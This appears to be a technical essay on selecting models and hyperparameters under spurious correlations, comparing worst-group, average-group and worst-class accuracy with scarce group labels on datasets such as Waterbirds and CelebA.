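The standard version uses half of the validation set's group labels for retraining and the other half to select a model by worst-group accuracy (WGA). Each half has about 66 waterbirds on land in Waterbirds and 91 blond men in CelebA. Test WGA was 90.9% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA.

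They then repeated the experiment with only 20%, 10% and 5% of the validation set's group labels. Dividing so few examples again seemed wasteful to them, so they used every one for retraining and chose the settings by WGA on those same examples, the training WGA. The results are means over three runs, with the standard deviation in brackets:

| Share of validation group labels | Waterbirds test WGA | CelebA test WGA |
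|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90.4% (1.0) | 89.6% (0.4) |
| 10% | 88.2% (0.9) | 87.6% (0.6) |
| 5% | 87.8% (1.3) | 87.3% (1.0) |

At 5%, the smallest group on Waterbirds had seven examples. Just Train Twice, selecting with a validation set of the same size, reached 76.0%.

Training WGA is an odd selection score because it rewards a close fit to the examples the model learned from. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a linear layer has low capacity and that a strong penalty prevents overfitting. The claim about capacity is weak for sets this small. The last layer of the ResNet-50 they used for images receives 2,048 features, and a linear classifier with that many features can fit any labelling of up to 2,049 points, unless the points are specially arranged. The 5% sample of Waterbirds has about 59 images, so the layer has far more capacity than it needs to memorise them, even though it has little compared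 with the whole network.

That leaves the penalty to limit overfitting, and training worst-group accuracy (WGA) is a poor basis for choosing the penalty's strength. A stronger penalty usually worsens the fit to the training data, so training WGA should tend to favour weak penalties. Yet Nguyen and colleagues used a penalty of 10 at the 5% level on Waterbirds, the largest value in their search. On CelebA they used 0.1, which is not among the four values they list. They do not explain how training WGA led to either choice, and their own judgement about overfitting may have contributed.

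In another of their results, the last layer was retrained on 30% of the Waterbirds training set and then classified all the minority images in that 30% correctly (43 landbirds on water and 18 waterbirds on land). The worst group was the 1,068 landbirds on land, a majority group, at 88.2%. Training WGA therefore measured accuracy on that group alone and could no longer reflect any difference in the minority groups. This is harmless if landbirds on land are also the worst group on new data, which may well happen when the correction overshoots, but the training data cannot show whether they are.

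When only 10% of the training set was used for retraining, including about six waterbirds on land, the worst-group loss was 0.183 on the retraining data and 0.389 on the test data. With 30%, the losses were close, at 0.25 and 0.27. So the loss on the retraining data was most misleading when the minority group was about as small as in the 5% trial. However, the penalty in the 5% trial was much stronger, which may have narrowed the gap there.

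The good results probably come more from the similarity of the candidates than from selecting by training WGA. When Nguyen and colleagues varied the penalty from 0 to 1 with about six waterbirds on land, test WGA stayed between 83.5% and 86.4%. When they varied the learning rate over the range of their small-sample search, using the 30% set, it stayed between 87.1% and 89.5%. An arbitrary choice among such settings would lower test WGA by a few points at most. The trials are therefore weak evidence that training WGA can select a model, though they are good evidence that seven examples can help to correct a last layer. Cross-validating the last layer on the same seven examples would have taken little compute and scored each example with a layer that was not fitted to it.

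CROIS may also have used more group labels than the 5% suggests. Nguyen and colleagues chose the first-stage network by average accuracy on the full validation set, which in principle needs only class labels. But they report a validation average of 97.6% and a validation WGA of 55.6% for the network they chose in the 30% experiment. That WGA implies at least 59 errors among 1,199 images, so the plain average was at most 95.1%. They probably weighted the average by each group's share of the training data, which requires a group label on every validation image. If they did the same in the smaller trials, those trials also relied indirectly on group labels for the full validation set. This would have made little difference to the results, since any of the seven checkpoints they tested between epochs 20 and 250 gave a final test WGA between 87.7% and 89.7%.

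### Holding out part of the training set

LaBonte and colleagues tried setting aside data without any group labels at all. They trained a network on 95% of the training set and retrained its last layer on the other 5%, with the classes balanced in both stages. They tuned nothing, so they needed no group labels for selection either. The table compares this with training on the whole set and adds the number of examples to expect in the worst group of the held-out 5%:

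| Dataset | Worst-group examples held out | WGA, whole set for training | WGA, 5% held out for retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 3 | 72.6% | 72.4% |
| CelebA | 69 | 66.3% | 74.1% |
| CivilComments | 889 | 60.2% | 80.7% |
| MultiNLI | 76 | 67.4% | 64.4% |

Retraining helped on CelebA and CivilComments even though the held-out data were as skewed as the rest. Blond men made up less than 1% of the held-out CelebA data, but a small share of a large dataset can still be dozens or hundreds of examples. Retraining did not help on Waterbirds, where the held-out data had about three waterbirds on land. A separate comparison gives 77.4% for Waterbirds, but this is the best result from four different splits, so it does not show what a developer would get from a split fixed in advance. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI did worse because the network needed the data they held out.

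In another experiment, they kept the retraining set the same size but replaced some worst-group examples with majority images of the same class, again balancing only the classes. On CelebA, WGA was 88.7% with 92 blond men, 78.2% with 23 and 61.1% with about two, compared with 44.1% for the ordinary network. On Waterbirds, the rule they describe for building the set gives about 33 images per group. WGA was 83.2% with half that number in each minority group, 73.6% with a quarter (about eight) and 63.1% with an eighth (about four). The ordinary network had 72.4%, so retraining with about eight examples per minority group barely helped, and retraining with about four lowered WGA.

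CROIS did much better with seven because Group DRO gives extra weight to the worst-off group, whereas in LaBonte and colleagues' experiment a few waterbirds on land were far outnumbered by waterbirds on water. Group labels for minority examples therefore matter a great deal in retraining when those examples are scarce. Majority examples matter less. When Nguyen and colleagues cut the other groups down to the size of the smallest, WGA changed by only about one point on Waterbirds and CelebA. A developer can therefore hold out majority images freely and ration only the minority ones.

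### Counting the labels used for selection

A method that uses few examples to correct for spurious correlations may still use many to select a model. POTER, which reached 89.8% WGA on Waterbirds with roughly 60 reference examples, is one such method. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* describes how POTER uses the reference examples to weight the training images, rather than training on them. It finds the way to shift the weight of the training images onto reference images of the same class with the smallest total difference in features. Training images that closely match the reference images get high weights, while plentiful images unlike them get low weights. With the full reference set, the mean weight was 10.19 for waterbirds on land and 0.31 for landbirds on land.

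The reference set contains only minority images, so 60 of them would include about 13 waterbirds on land and 47 landbirds on water. POTER's developers note that 60 images are about 1% of the training and validation data. However, they chose the settings and the checkpoint by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, and they state that they changed only the size of the reference set in this test. So selection apparently still used group labels on all 1,199 validation images.

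The table sets this beside the other Waterbirds results:

| Result | Waterbirds on land used for correction | Group labels used for selection | Test WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROIS, half of the validation set | about 66 | about 600 | 90.9% |
| CROIS, 5% of the validation group labels | 7 | No others, except perhaps in choosing the network | 87.8% |
| CROIS, 10% of the training set | about 6 | 1,199 | 83.5% |
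| LaBonte and colleagues, 5% of the training set | about 3 | None | 72.4% |
| POTER, reduced reference set | about 13 | Apparently 1,199 | 89.8% |

CROIS did better with seven examples for correction and none set aside for selection than with about six for correction and the whole validation set for selection. The comparison is not clean, because Nguyen and colleagues tuned the penalty and learning rate only in the first case, and the validation set has a better balance of groups than the training set. Still, it shows that a large selection set does not make up for a poor retraining set.

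None of these trials covers the case of a developer who has ten minority examples in total. The networks trained on most or all of the 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water in the training set, even when the method ignored their group labels. Delzer and Bender used the datasets closest to this case but did not try cross-validation.

### A rule of choice

The boundaries below are judgement. Experiments support only parts of the advice, as the last column shows.

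| Examples in the smallest minority group | Division | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | Fix all settings in advance and use every example for correction | Judgement. Two validation images per group sometimes misled Delzer and Bender's search |
| 5 to 20 | Cross-validate by group with about ten configurations at most, then refit on everything | CROIS worked with seven examples for retraining. The use of cross-validation is judgement |
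| 20 to 100 | Cross-validate the last layer, or split in half if the method retrains the whole network | Judgement |
| More than 100 | Split in half, choose the settings, then refit on everything | Deep Feature Reweighting did well this way on Waterbirds and CelebA |

With fewer than five minority examples, correcting the model should take priority over validation, because so few images cannot rank configurations. However, LaBonte and colleagues found that in tests with very few group annotations, Deep Feature Reweighting, which retrains on the annotated examples, lost more accuracy than SELF, which uses them only for model selection. But SELF could also learn from held-out examples without group labels, and a developer with fewer than five minority examples in total has no others to learn from.

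The developer with ten examples per group can cross-validate either the whole training procedure or only the last layer. If the network starts from random weights, cross-validating the whole procedure is safer, even though it means training the network five times, because learning features that work without the background requires some minority examples. If the network is already pretrained on varied images, holding back all ten examples for the last layer is a reasonable risk.

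## Choosing the selection score and limiting the search

Once a developer has results for every candidate on the same few minority examples, they still have to decide how to combine the group results into a selection score and how many candidates to compare. For now, we assume that the group labels are correct.

### What each score favours

Average accuracy is precise but mostly measures the majority groups. WGA is computed from the worst group alone, so it has that group's sampling error. AGA lies between them because a failure in one group lowers it, but every group contributes to the score.

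Two pairs of models show how this affects a choice. The first pair is Models A and B from the earlier example of 1,000 images, with their accuracies there treated as the true ones. Model B's WGA is 35 points higher, but its average accuracy is 3.2 points lower. In the second pair, Model G gets 97% of each majority group and 83% of each minority group right, and Model H gets 94% and 80%, so G is three points better everywhere. The table gives the chance that each score ranks the better model first on a new validation set with the same group sizes, if the models make their mistakes independently and a coin toss settles ties:

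| Selection score | B ahead of A | G ahead of H |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | under 0.1% | 99.9% |
| AGA | 99.7% | 79% |
| WGA | 99% | 64% |
| Half average accuracy, half WGA | 99% | 75% |

These chances depend on the gap between the two models' expected scores, relative to the standard error of the difference. That standard error is about one point for average accuracy, four for AGA and between 9 and 14 for WGA. Average accuracy is therefore the best guide when the candidates differ in general quality and the worst when they differ in how much they rely on the background. In the second case, more validation data of the same kind would only make average accuracy favour Model A more reliably.

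WGA also becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. SpuCoSun, a dataset built by Joshi and colleagues, has 16 groups, 12 of them minority groups, and about 100 validation images per group. A model with a true accuracy of 70% on all 12 minority groups would have an expected validation WGA of about 62%, because the downward bias of WGA grows with the number of weak groups. The standard error of its AGA would be about one point. Joshi and colleagues found that the gap between worst-group and average accuracy widened with the number of groups. They attribute this mainly to how hard it is to find settings that suit every weak group at once.

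### When the overall loss is the better guide

Zhang and colleagues compared tuning for overall loss with tuning for worst-group loss in a simulation. The task was to fit a curve to noisy points on a line divided into overlapping groups. Three of the four methods start with one predictor for all the data and repeatedly replace it on a group where another predictor would do better by more than a threshold, which is the main setting to tune. The fourth, Sleeping Expert, makes randomised predictions, and its setting is a learning rate.

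They arranged the groups so that the overall loss and the worst-group loss conflicted. The smallest group was also the hardest to fit, and it overlapped with a larger group. Updating the predictor on the larger group lowered the overall loss but could raise the loss on the smallest group. Tuning for the overall loss therefore encouraged more updates, whereas tuning for the worst-group loss tended to prevent the update on the larger group.

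With 26,000 training points per run, averaged over 20 runs, tuning for either the overall or the worst-group loss lowered that loss. For Sleeping Expert, however, tuning for the worst-group loss lowered it only slightly and raised the overall loss substantially. With 260 training points per run, again over 20 runs, tuning for the worst-group loss became unreliable, and Sleeping Expert ended with a higher worst-group loss than when tuned for the overall loss. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning for the target measure when validation data are plentiful, and say that the overall loss is often more reliable when they are scarce.

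This seems to contradict the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, where tuning for average accuracy lowered the test WGA of several methods by 14 to 53 points. Both results are possible because bias and noise in a selection score can each lower the WGA of the chosen model. A biased score with little noise chooses nearly the same model on every validation sample, so its shortfall is the difference in WGA between that model and the best one. A noisy score chooses a different model on each sample, so its shortfall is the average of that difference over its choices. The overall loss is the better score only when its shortfall from bias is smaller than the noisy score's shortfall.

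When the spurious correlation is strong, selecting by overall loss can lower worst-group accuracy by tens of points, so even a noisy minority score may do better. The overall loss is more useful when all the candidates correct for the correlation to a similar degree, for example when they differ only in the learning rate used to retrain the last layer. The simulation may overstate the problem with the worst-group score, because smaller training sets make the models themselves more variable. It had no images or neural networks, so its exact sample sizes offer little guidance for Waterbirds.

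AGA is a reasonable default when the correlation is strong and the validation set has only a handful of minority examples. It will be noisy if some groups have only two images, but WGA will be noisier.

### Accuracy or loss

Each of these scores can use the loss instead of accuracy, which helps to separate models with equal accuracy. For a classifier, the usual loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Suppose a minority group has two validation images and two models classify both correctly, one with probabilities of 95% and 60% and the other with 55% and 52%. Both models have an accuracy of 100% on the group, but their mean losses are 0.28 and 0.63.

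However, the loss has no upper limit, so one confident mistake can dominate a small group's mean loss. Suppose a model classifies 12 of 13 images correctly with a probability of 95% each, but gives the correct class only 0.1% on the last image. Its mean loss is 0.58. A less confident model that classifies ten images correctly at 65% each, and gives the correct class 40% on the three it gets wrong, has a mean loss of 0.54. It therefore ranks first despite making three times as many mistakes. A single wrong class label in the validation set could have the same effect. Capping the loss of each example would reduce this effect.

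In preliminary comparisons, Delzer and Bender saw no substantial difference between selecting by average group accuracy (AGA) and by average group loss. A developer can therefore reasonably use AGA as the main score and average group loss to break ties.

### Mixing average and worst-group accuracy

A weighted mean lets a developer choose how much the average should count:

mixed score = *w* × WGA + (1 − *w*) × average accuracy

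Models A and B score equally when *w* is about 8%, and B scores higher above that, so a developer who wants to avoid models like A needs a much larger *w*. Lowering *w* shrinks the noise in the WGA term and the real differences in WGA by the same proportion. The mixture therefore improves on WGA only if average accuracy provides useful information about the candidates, as it does for Models G and H.

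Results from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) show how the weight on WGA, *w*, can decide between two close models. The method trains a classifier against a second model that gives more weight to examples with high loss. The second model is restricted to simple rules so that it picks out a recognisable group instead of a random set of mislabelled examples. On CelebA, one version had a test WGA of 80.9% and an average accuracy of 86.7%, and another had 80.4% and 87.7%. The mixed score favours the first version only if *w* is above two thirds. The half-point difference in WGA is comparable with the standard errors, which are 0.6 points or less, so the one-point difference in average accuracy is a firmer basis for choosing between them. Anyone who uses a mixture should fix *w* before seeing such results, because otherwise it becomes another setting to tune.

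If all validation groups are the same size, plain accuracy equals AGA, so a mixture is less necessary. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* uses some validation group labels for its main results but also reports decent performance on some datasets with only a balanced validation set.

### Shortlisting by overall accuracy

Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, used the two scores one after the other. They worked with training sets in which about 10% of the examples had group labels, and chose hyperparameters with a procedure that they credit to Donini and colleagues (2018):

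1. Rank all configurations by overall accuracy and keep the top five.
2. Among those five, choose the one with the highest accuracy on the minority group.

The second step compares only five candidates on the noisy minority score instead of the whole search, so there are fewer chances for a lucky result. But the first step can remove every well-corrected model. Model B never reaches the second step if the search contains five configurations like Model A.

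The danger depends on the make-up of the validation set. Overall accuracy reflects the minority groups well on the standard Waterbirds validation set, where they make up half the images, but not on CelebA, where blond men make up less than 1%. When Lokhande and colleagues gave Group DRO all the group labels, it reached 83% minority accuracy on Waterbirds, close to the 84.6% that Sagawa and colleagues obtained without their adjustment for group size. On CelebA it reached 80%, compared with 86.7% and 88.3% in Sagawa and colleagues' two successful set-ups. If Lokhande and colleagues used the standard validation sets, one would expect the shortlist to produce this pattern. However, they attribute the differences to how they drew training batches, and they did not compare the shortlist with selection by minority accuracy alone.

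When the correlation is strong, it is safer to reverse the steps by first discarding the candidates with clearly poor minority accuracy, then ranking the rest by AGA or average accuracy. For example, if the best candidate classifies 12 of 13 minority images correctly, getting only five right is a good reason to discard a candidate, but getting ten right is not.

### Adjusting for the size of a group

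Plain WGA treats 50% accuracy on four images as seriously as 50% on 400. Shrinkage reduces this problem by pulling each measured accuracy towards a typical value, with a stronger pull for small groups:

shrunken accuracy = (*k* + *mμ*) / (*n* + *m*)

Here *k* is the number of correct answers out of *n*, *μ* is the typical accuracy, and *m* sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward *μ*. This is equivalent to adding *m* imaginary examples with an accuracy of *μ*. A lower confidence bound instead scores each group by the bottom of its confidence interval, so a small group scores low until there is enough evidence that its accuracy is high.

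In the following invented example, one minority group has four validation images and the other has 50. Shrinkage uses a *μ* of 75% and an *m* of 10, which would suit candidates whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 13 points. The last column uses the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval. Each score is the lower of the two group values:

| Model | Group of 4 | Group of 50 | WGA | WGA after shrinkage | Lowest Wilson bound |
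|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 2 correct | 45 correct | 50% | **68%** | 15% |
| K | 4 correct | 30 correct | 60% | 63% | **46%** |
| L | 3 correct | 31 correct | **62%** | 64% | 30% |

WGA selects Model L. Shrinkage selects Model J, because two mistakes on four images are weak evidence of a problem, whereas 19 or 20 mistakes on 50 images are strong evidence. The lower bound selects Model K, the only model with no mistakes in the tiny group. Shrinkage suits a developer who wants the best expected result and has a believable value for *μ*. The lower bound is better if an undetected failure would have very serious consequences.

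One option for *μ* is the mean accuracy of all the candidates on the group. Pulling each model's group accuracy towards the model's own average accuracy would be a mistake, because a model that relies on the background has a high average and would gain from the adjustment.

Neither adjustment helps when the same small group is the worst group for every candidate. All the candidates then have the same *n*, so both formulas leave their order unchanged. Zhang et al., Idrissi et al., Joshi et al. and Lokhande et al. all selected models by unadjusted scores, so their experiments cannot show whether either adjustment improves the choice. The argument for both adjustments rests on calculations like this one.

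### How large the search should be

A noisy score limits what a larger search can gain. Suppose the candidates' true accuracies on the worst group are roughly bell-shaped around 80% with a standard deviation *τ* of 5 points, and the measurement has a standard error *σ*. The winner of a search over *k* independent candidates then beats the average candidate, in true accuracy, by an expected

*E*ₖ × *τ*² / √(*τ*² + *σ*²)

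where *E*ₖ is the expected maximum of *k* draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.2 for five draws, 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for 50.

| Configurations | Gain with 2 examples | Gain with 13 examples | Gain with 182 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 points | 2.4 points | 5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | 3.2 points | 6.6 points |
| 50 | 2.0 points | 4.6 points | 9.7 points |

Going from 10 configurations to 50 takes five times as much training. It adds about three points with 182 examples but less than one point with two examples.

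In this calculation a larger search never hurts, because the extra candidates are as good on average as the first ones. A poor model can win by luck when a developer widens the search to include many weak settings. A grid taken from earlier work on similar data avoids many of these settings. The developer should also fix the grid before looking at any scores, since adding values around a lucky winner gives more chances to models that do well on the same few images.

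A search can also be too small, because a poor configuration can lower WGA by over 70% even within carefully chosen ranges. On UrbanCars, which has eight groups, Joshi and colleagues chose from 16 random configurations per method and improved on previously published WGAs by 23% on average and by up to 37%. Relying on a single untested configuration is therefore risky unless the method has worked with the same settings on similar data.

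Their procedure also shows how to allocate a limited number of training runs. They ran each of the 16 configurations once, then ran the three with the highest validation WGA with three random seeds each. That makes 25 runs, compared with 48 for running every configuration three times. Repeating a run averages out random variation from the starting weights and data order, but not from the choice of validation sample, because every run is evaluated on the same images.

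### Methods that need less tuning

A developer can also reduce the damage from a poor choice by using a method whose settings matter less. Idrissi and colleagues compared ordinary training, Just Train Twice and Group DRO with four simple ways to balance the data. Subsampling discards examples at random until all classes, or all groups, are the same size as the smallest one. Reweighting keeps every example but draws from the smaller classes or groups more often.

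For each method and dataset, they reported the range of test WGA among the best five of 50 random configurations. They also calculated how much WGA fell, averaged over the four datasets, when they considered only models without early stopping or a strong weight penalty:

| Method | Settings tuned | Range on CelebA | Range on Waterbirds | Range on MultiNLI | Range on CivilComments | Fall without early stopping or strong penalty |
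|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 9.4 |
| Just Train Twice | 6 | 5.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 9.9 |
| Class reweighting | 4 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 15.7 | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 4 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 8.7 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
| Group reweighting | 4 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 12.0 |
| Group subsampling | 4 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| Group DRO | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 10.3 |

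(All ranges and falls are in percentage points. The number of settings includes the stopping point.)

The three methods that train with group labels have ranges of at most 2.7 points, while the other methods' ranges reach 15.7 points. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that a search with fewer than 50 configurations would find a good one for these three methods. A random ten of the 50 would include at least one of the best five 69% of the time, and a random 20 would 93% of the time. But the developer still has to recognise the good configuration, and the ranges cover only the best five configurations, not the other 45. The learning rate mattered most, and for several methods the best five configurations all used the same one. A developer who can vary only one setting should probably vary the learning rate.

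Group subsampling stands out because it barely depends on early stopping or a strong penalty. It took a median of five minutes per epoch and reached a mean WGA of 78.8%, compared with 39 minutes and 80.5% for Group DRO. But it discards too much data when the smallest group is tiny. With four groups and ten examples in the smallest, it would train the network on only 40 images. It then makes more sense to balance the groups only when retraining the last layer, as Deep Feature Reweighting does.

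### When to stop training

Early stopping can add hundreds of checkpoints to a search, and not every method needs it. Idrissi and colleagues found that the WGA of class reweighting, group reweighting and Group DRO peaked early and then declined, whereas group subsampling stayed more stable through long training. On Waterbirds, where training could last 360 epochs, the best configurations stopped on average after these numbers of epochs:

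| Method | Best stopping epoch |
|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 3 |
| Group DRO | 6 |
| Class reweighting | 109 |
| Group subsampling | 175 |
| Ordinary training | 257 |

Group reweighting may peak early because stopping after a few epochs resembles subsampling, as Idrissi and colleagues point out. If each epoch draws 4,795 images and all four groups are equally likely, three epochs include each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 64 times but miss about a third of the landbirds on land. With longer training, the network can memorise the repeated minority images, and the weights then lose their effect. In the simplest case, a linear classifier that can separate the classes perfectly ends up at the same boundary whatever the weights, because the boundary depends only on the examples closest to it. Subsampling removes examples, so it can move the boundary even without early stopping.

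A fixed number of epochs is therefore a reasonable choice for group subsampling. For Group DRO and group reweighting, it is safe only if the learning rate and penalty are also fixed. Among the five best group reweighting configurations on Waterbirds, the stopping epoch had a mean of 89 and a standard deviation of 101, so no single number of epochs would have suited all five.

A developer who does need early stopping can smooth the validation curve first. Suppose a model gets these numbers of 13 minority images right over ten epochs:

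9, 8, 12, 8, 9, 10, 11, 11, 11, 10

The highest single score is at epoch 3, but the scores on either side suggest it was a fluke. Averaging each score with its two neighbours gives 9.3 at epoch 3 and 11 at epoch 8, so epoch 8 has the higher smoothed score. The developer should choose the window width in advance and keep it narrow for methods that peak early. A three-epoch window would blur a peak at epoch 3, but scoring the model several times per epoch allows a shorter window. Smoothing removes fluctuations between neighbouring checkpoints, but it cannot correct a curve that is too high throughout because the 13 images are unusually easy.

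### Candidates that tie

Accuracy on 13 minority images can take only 14 values, so several configurations will often tie for the highest score. The average group loss is a better tie-breaker than average accuracy, which would favour the models that rely most on the background.

Another option is to keep all the tied models and average their predicted probabilities. This avoids relying on one arbitrary choice, but it works only if most of the tied models are good. Suppose we take the majority vote of three models whose errors are independent. If each model is 80% accurate on a minority group, the majority vote is right 90% of the time. If each is only 30% accurate, the vote is right 22% of the time, worse than any single model. Real models make similar mistakes, so both effects would be smaller. Before averaging, a developer should use whatever minority evidence there is to remove the weak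 candidates.

Running several networks also increases the compute needed for each prediction. Averaging the weights into one model avoids this, but it works reliably only for closely related models, such as last layers fitted to the same features. Averaging the weights of networks trained separately from random starting points usually produces a poor model, because the same unit can have a different function in each network.

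### Cheaper selection for methods that infer groups

Methods such as Just Train Twice infer the groups in a first stage, so a full search requires training a second model for every combination of settings from the two stages. With ten settings for each stage, the second model must be trained 100 times. Joshi and colleagues estimate that selection takes about 100 times as much computation for these methods as for others.

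Joshi and colleagues suggest judging the first stage on its own. The developer applies each way of inferring groups to validation images with true group labels, measures how accurately it separates majority from minority examples, and uses only the best one in the second stage. In the example above, this takes ten runs of the first stage and ten final trainings. Across three datasets, they found strong positive correlations between the accuracy of the inferred groups and the final test WGA, although the correlation was somewhat weaker for SPARE, which infers groups by clustering a network's early outputs.

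Scoring the inferred groups saves computation but doesn't reduce the need for group labels, because with only two minority images in the validation set, this score is as unreliable as WGA. The score also needs to give minority examples enough weight. If 99% of the validation images belong to majority groups, a first stage that labels every image "majority" is 99% accurate but finds no minority images. Averaging its accuracy on the true majority images with its accuracy on the true minority images lowers its score to 50%.

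## Selecting without reliable group labels

A developer must know which group each validation image belongs to in order to calculate AGA or WGA. Most published correction methods assume the developer has this information. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the 2026 paper that introduced POTER, compares eleven correction methods, all of which use group labels on the validation data. But a developer may have only class labels, or group labels that an algorithm has guessed.

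The simplest substitute is worst-class accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for each class. A more elaborate one is to infer groups with an algorithm and take the lowest accuracy over those. (Feedback accuracy also needs no group labels, but it requires a generator and a teacher.)

### Why worst-class accuracy can stand in for WGA

The accuracy of a class is the mean of its groups' accuracies, weighted by group size. In CelebA's validation set, 182 of the 3,056 images of blond people show men, so blond men are 0.9% of all images but 6% of the blond class. If a correction raised accuracy on blond men from 47% to 81% and changed nothing else, average accuracy would rise by 0.3 points and accuracy on the blond class by 2 points.

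Two points is still a weak signal. Worst-class accuracy probably works on CelebA mainly because the errors in both blond groups have a common cause. Only 15% of the portraits show blond people, so an ordinary model is biased towards "not blond" and misses some blond women as well as many blond men. A configuration that corrects this bias helps both groups, so accuracy on blond women is some evidence of accuracy on blond men. The blond class also has many more images than blond men alone, which makes its accuracy estimate more precise. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 0.7 points for the class and 3 points for blond men.

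A high class accuracy can even guarantee something about the minority group. Let *c* be the accuracy of the class and *s* the share of the class that belongs to the minority group. In the worst case, all the errors fall in the minority group, so its accuracy is at least

1 − (1 − *c*) / *s*

For blond men, *s* is 6%, so a class accuracy of 97% guarantees a group accuracy of only about 50%, and a class accuracy of 94% guarantees nothing. In the standard Waterbirds validation set, *s* is 50% in both classes, so a class accuracy of 94% guarantees a group accuracy of 88%.

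### A balanced example in which it fails

Suppose a validation set has 500 landbirds and 500 waterbirds, and 95% of each class appears on its usual background. Model M uses only the background, while Model N recognises the birds but makes some mistakes in every group.

| Group | Images | Model M correct | Model N correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
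| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0 (0%) | 23 (92%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 475 (100%) | 437 (92%) |
| **Average accuracy** | | 95% | 92% |
| **Worst-class accuracy** | | 95% | 92% |
| **WGA** | | 0% | 92% |

Selecting by worst-class accuracy gives Model M. The shortcut works equally well in both classes, so both have the same accuracy, and worst-class accuracy equals average accuracy. More validation images in the same proportions would not help.

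Some developers instead select the model with the smallest gap between class accuracies. This doesn't distinguish these two models either, because the gap is zero for both.

### Tests of worst-class accuracy

In the largest test, reported in *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 training methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. For each method they tried 16 random configurations, then repeated the best one with three random seeds.

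To compare selection scores, they took six of the datasets and looked at when each score would have stopped training. They recorded the validation scores throughout each run, found the checkpoint with the best value of each score, and compared its test WGA with that of an oracle that picks the checkpoint with the best WGA. The table gives the average loss in percentage points:

| Selection score | CelebA | CheXpert | CivilComments | MIMIC-CXR | MIMICNotes | MetaShift | Mean |
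|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Mean of the class accuracies | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Smallest gap between class accuracies | 6.1 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Average accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 5.1 | 19.9 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

(CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR are collections of chest X-rays, MIMICNotes uses clinical notes to predict death, and MetaShift contains cats and dogs.)

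Selecting models by worst-class accuracy lost far less worst-group accuracy than selecting by average accuracy on every dataset except MetaShift, where the choice of score hardly mattered. On CelebA it still lost 5 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so the loss was much larger for some models.

Waterbirds is not among the six datasets, and several of the six have a strong class imbalance. Yang and colleagues also found that drawing equally many training examples from each class, without group labels, raised WGA from 57.6% to 74.1% on CelebA and from 41.7% to 74.3% on CheXpert, but only from 69.1% to 70.0% on Waterbirds. This suggests that much of the worst group's error on CelebA and CheXpert comes from belonging to a rare class, which worst-class accuracy can detect. The 1.8-point average is therefore weak evidence about data like the example of Models M and N, where the classes are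 equally common.

Yang and colleagues also used worst-class accuracy to choose whole configurations. They report that selecting this way, without group labels on the validation set, lowered WGA by less than 2% on average. Two of the 12 datasets, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no annotated spurious feature, so removing group labels could change little there. Including them in the average would make the loss look smaller.

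The results for individual methods are less reassuring. Just Train Twice reached a WGA of 71.2% on Waterbirds and 48.3% on CelebA when selected by worst-class accuracy. Liu and colleagues selected by true WGA and reached 86.7% and 81.1% with the same method. The two teams searched different configurations, so the selection score may explain only part of the gap. But on CelebA, Just Train Twice also did worse than ordinary training when both were selected by worst-class accuracy.

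Worst-class accuracy also does not account for false alarms. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of each class in the CelebA validation set. It labels 2,750 blond people "blond", but also 1,681 people who are not blond, so its precision on the blond class, the share of its "blond" answers that are right, is only 62%. A model that correctly classifies 80% of blond people and 97% of the others has a precision of 83%, but a lower worst-class accuracy. Yang and colleagues also found that models with a higher WGA tended to have a lower precision on their worst class. A developer who cares about false alarms, as a hospital would, should set a minimum precision before ranking the candidates.

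### Two methods that rely on class-based selection

Evidential Alignment, the method from *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, uses no group labels at any stage. It trains the last layer to output an amount of evidence for each class, *e*₁ to *e*ₖ, and calculates the model's uncertainty about an image as

*u* = *K* / ((*e*₁ + 1) + … + (*e*ₖ + 1))

where *K* is the number of classes. With no evidence for any class, *u* is 1, and it falls as evidence accumulates. The method then retrains the last layer on half of the validation set, with equal numbers from each class. Images that the first model classified correctly get a weight of 1, and the others get a weight of *u*. The other half of the validation set serves for selection.

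The paper names three selection scores, average accuracy, worst-class accuracy and WGA, and states that its developers tested all three. They adopted worst-class accuracy so as to compare fairly with other methods that have no group labels, but they published no comparison of the three. The paper therefore supports worst-class accuracy only indirectly, through the results of the models it selected. The table sets their test WGA beside that of Deep Feature Reweighting, which uses group labels both for retraining and for selection:

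| Dataset | Evidential Alignment, no group labels | Deep Feature Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 84.4% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 74.5% | 70.8% |
| CivilComments | 80.2% | 81.8% |

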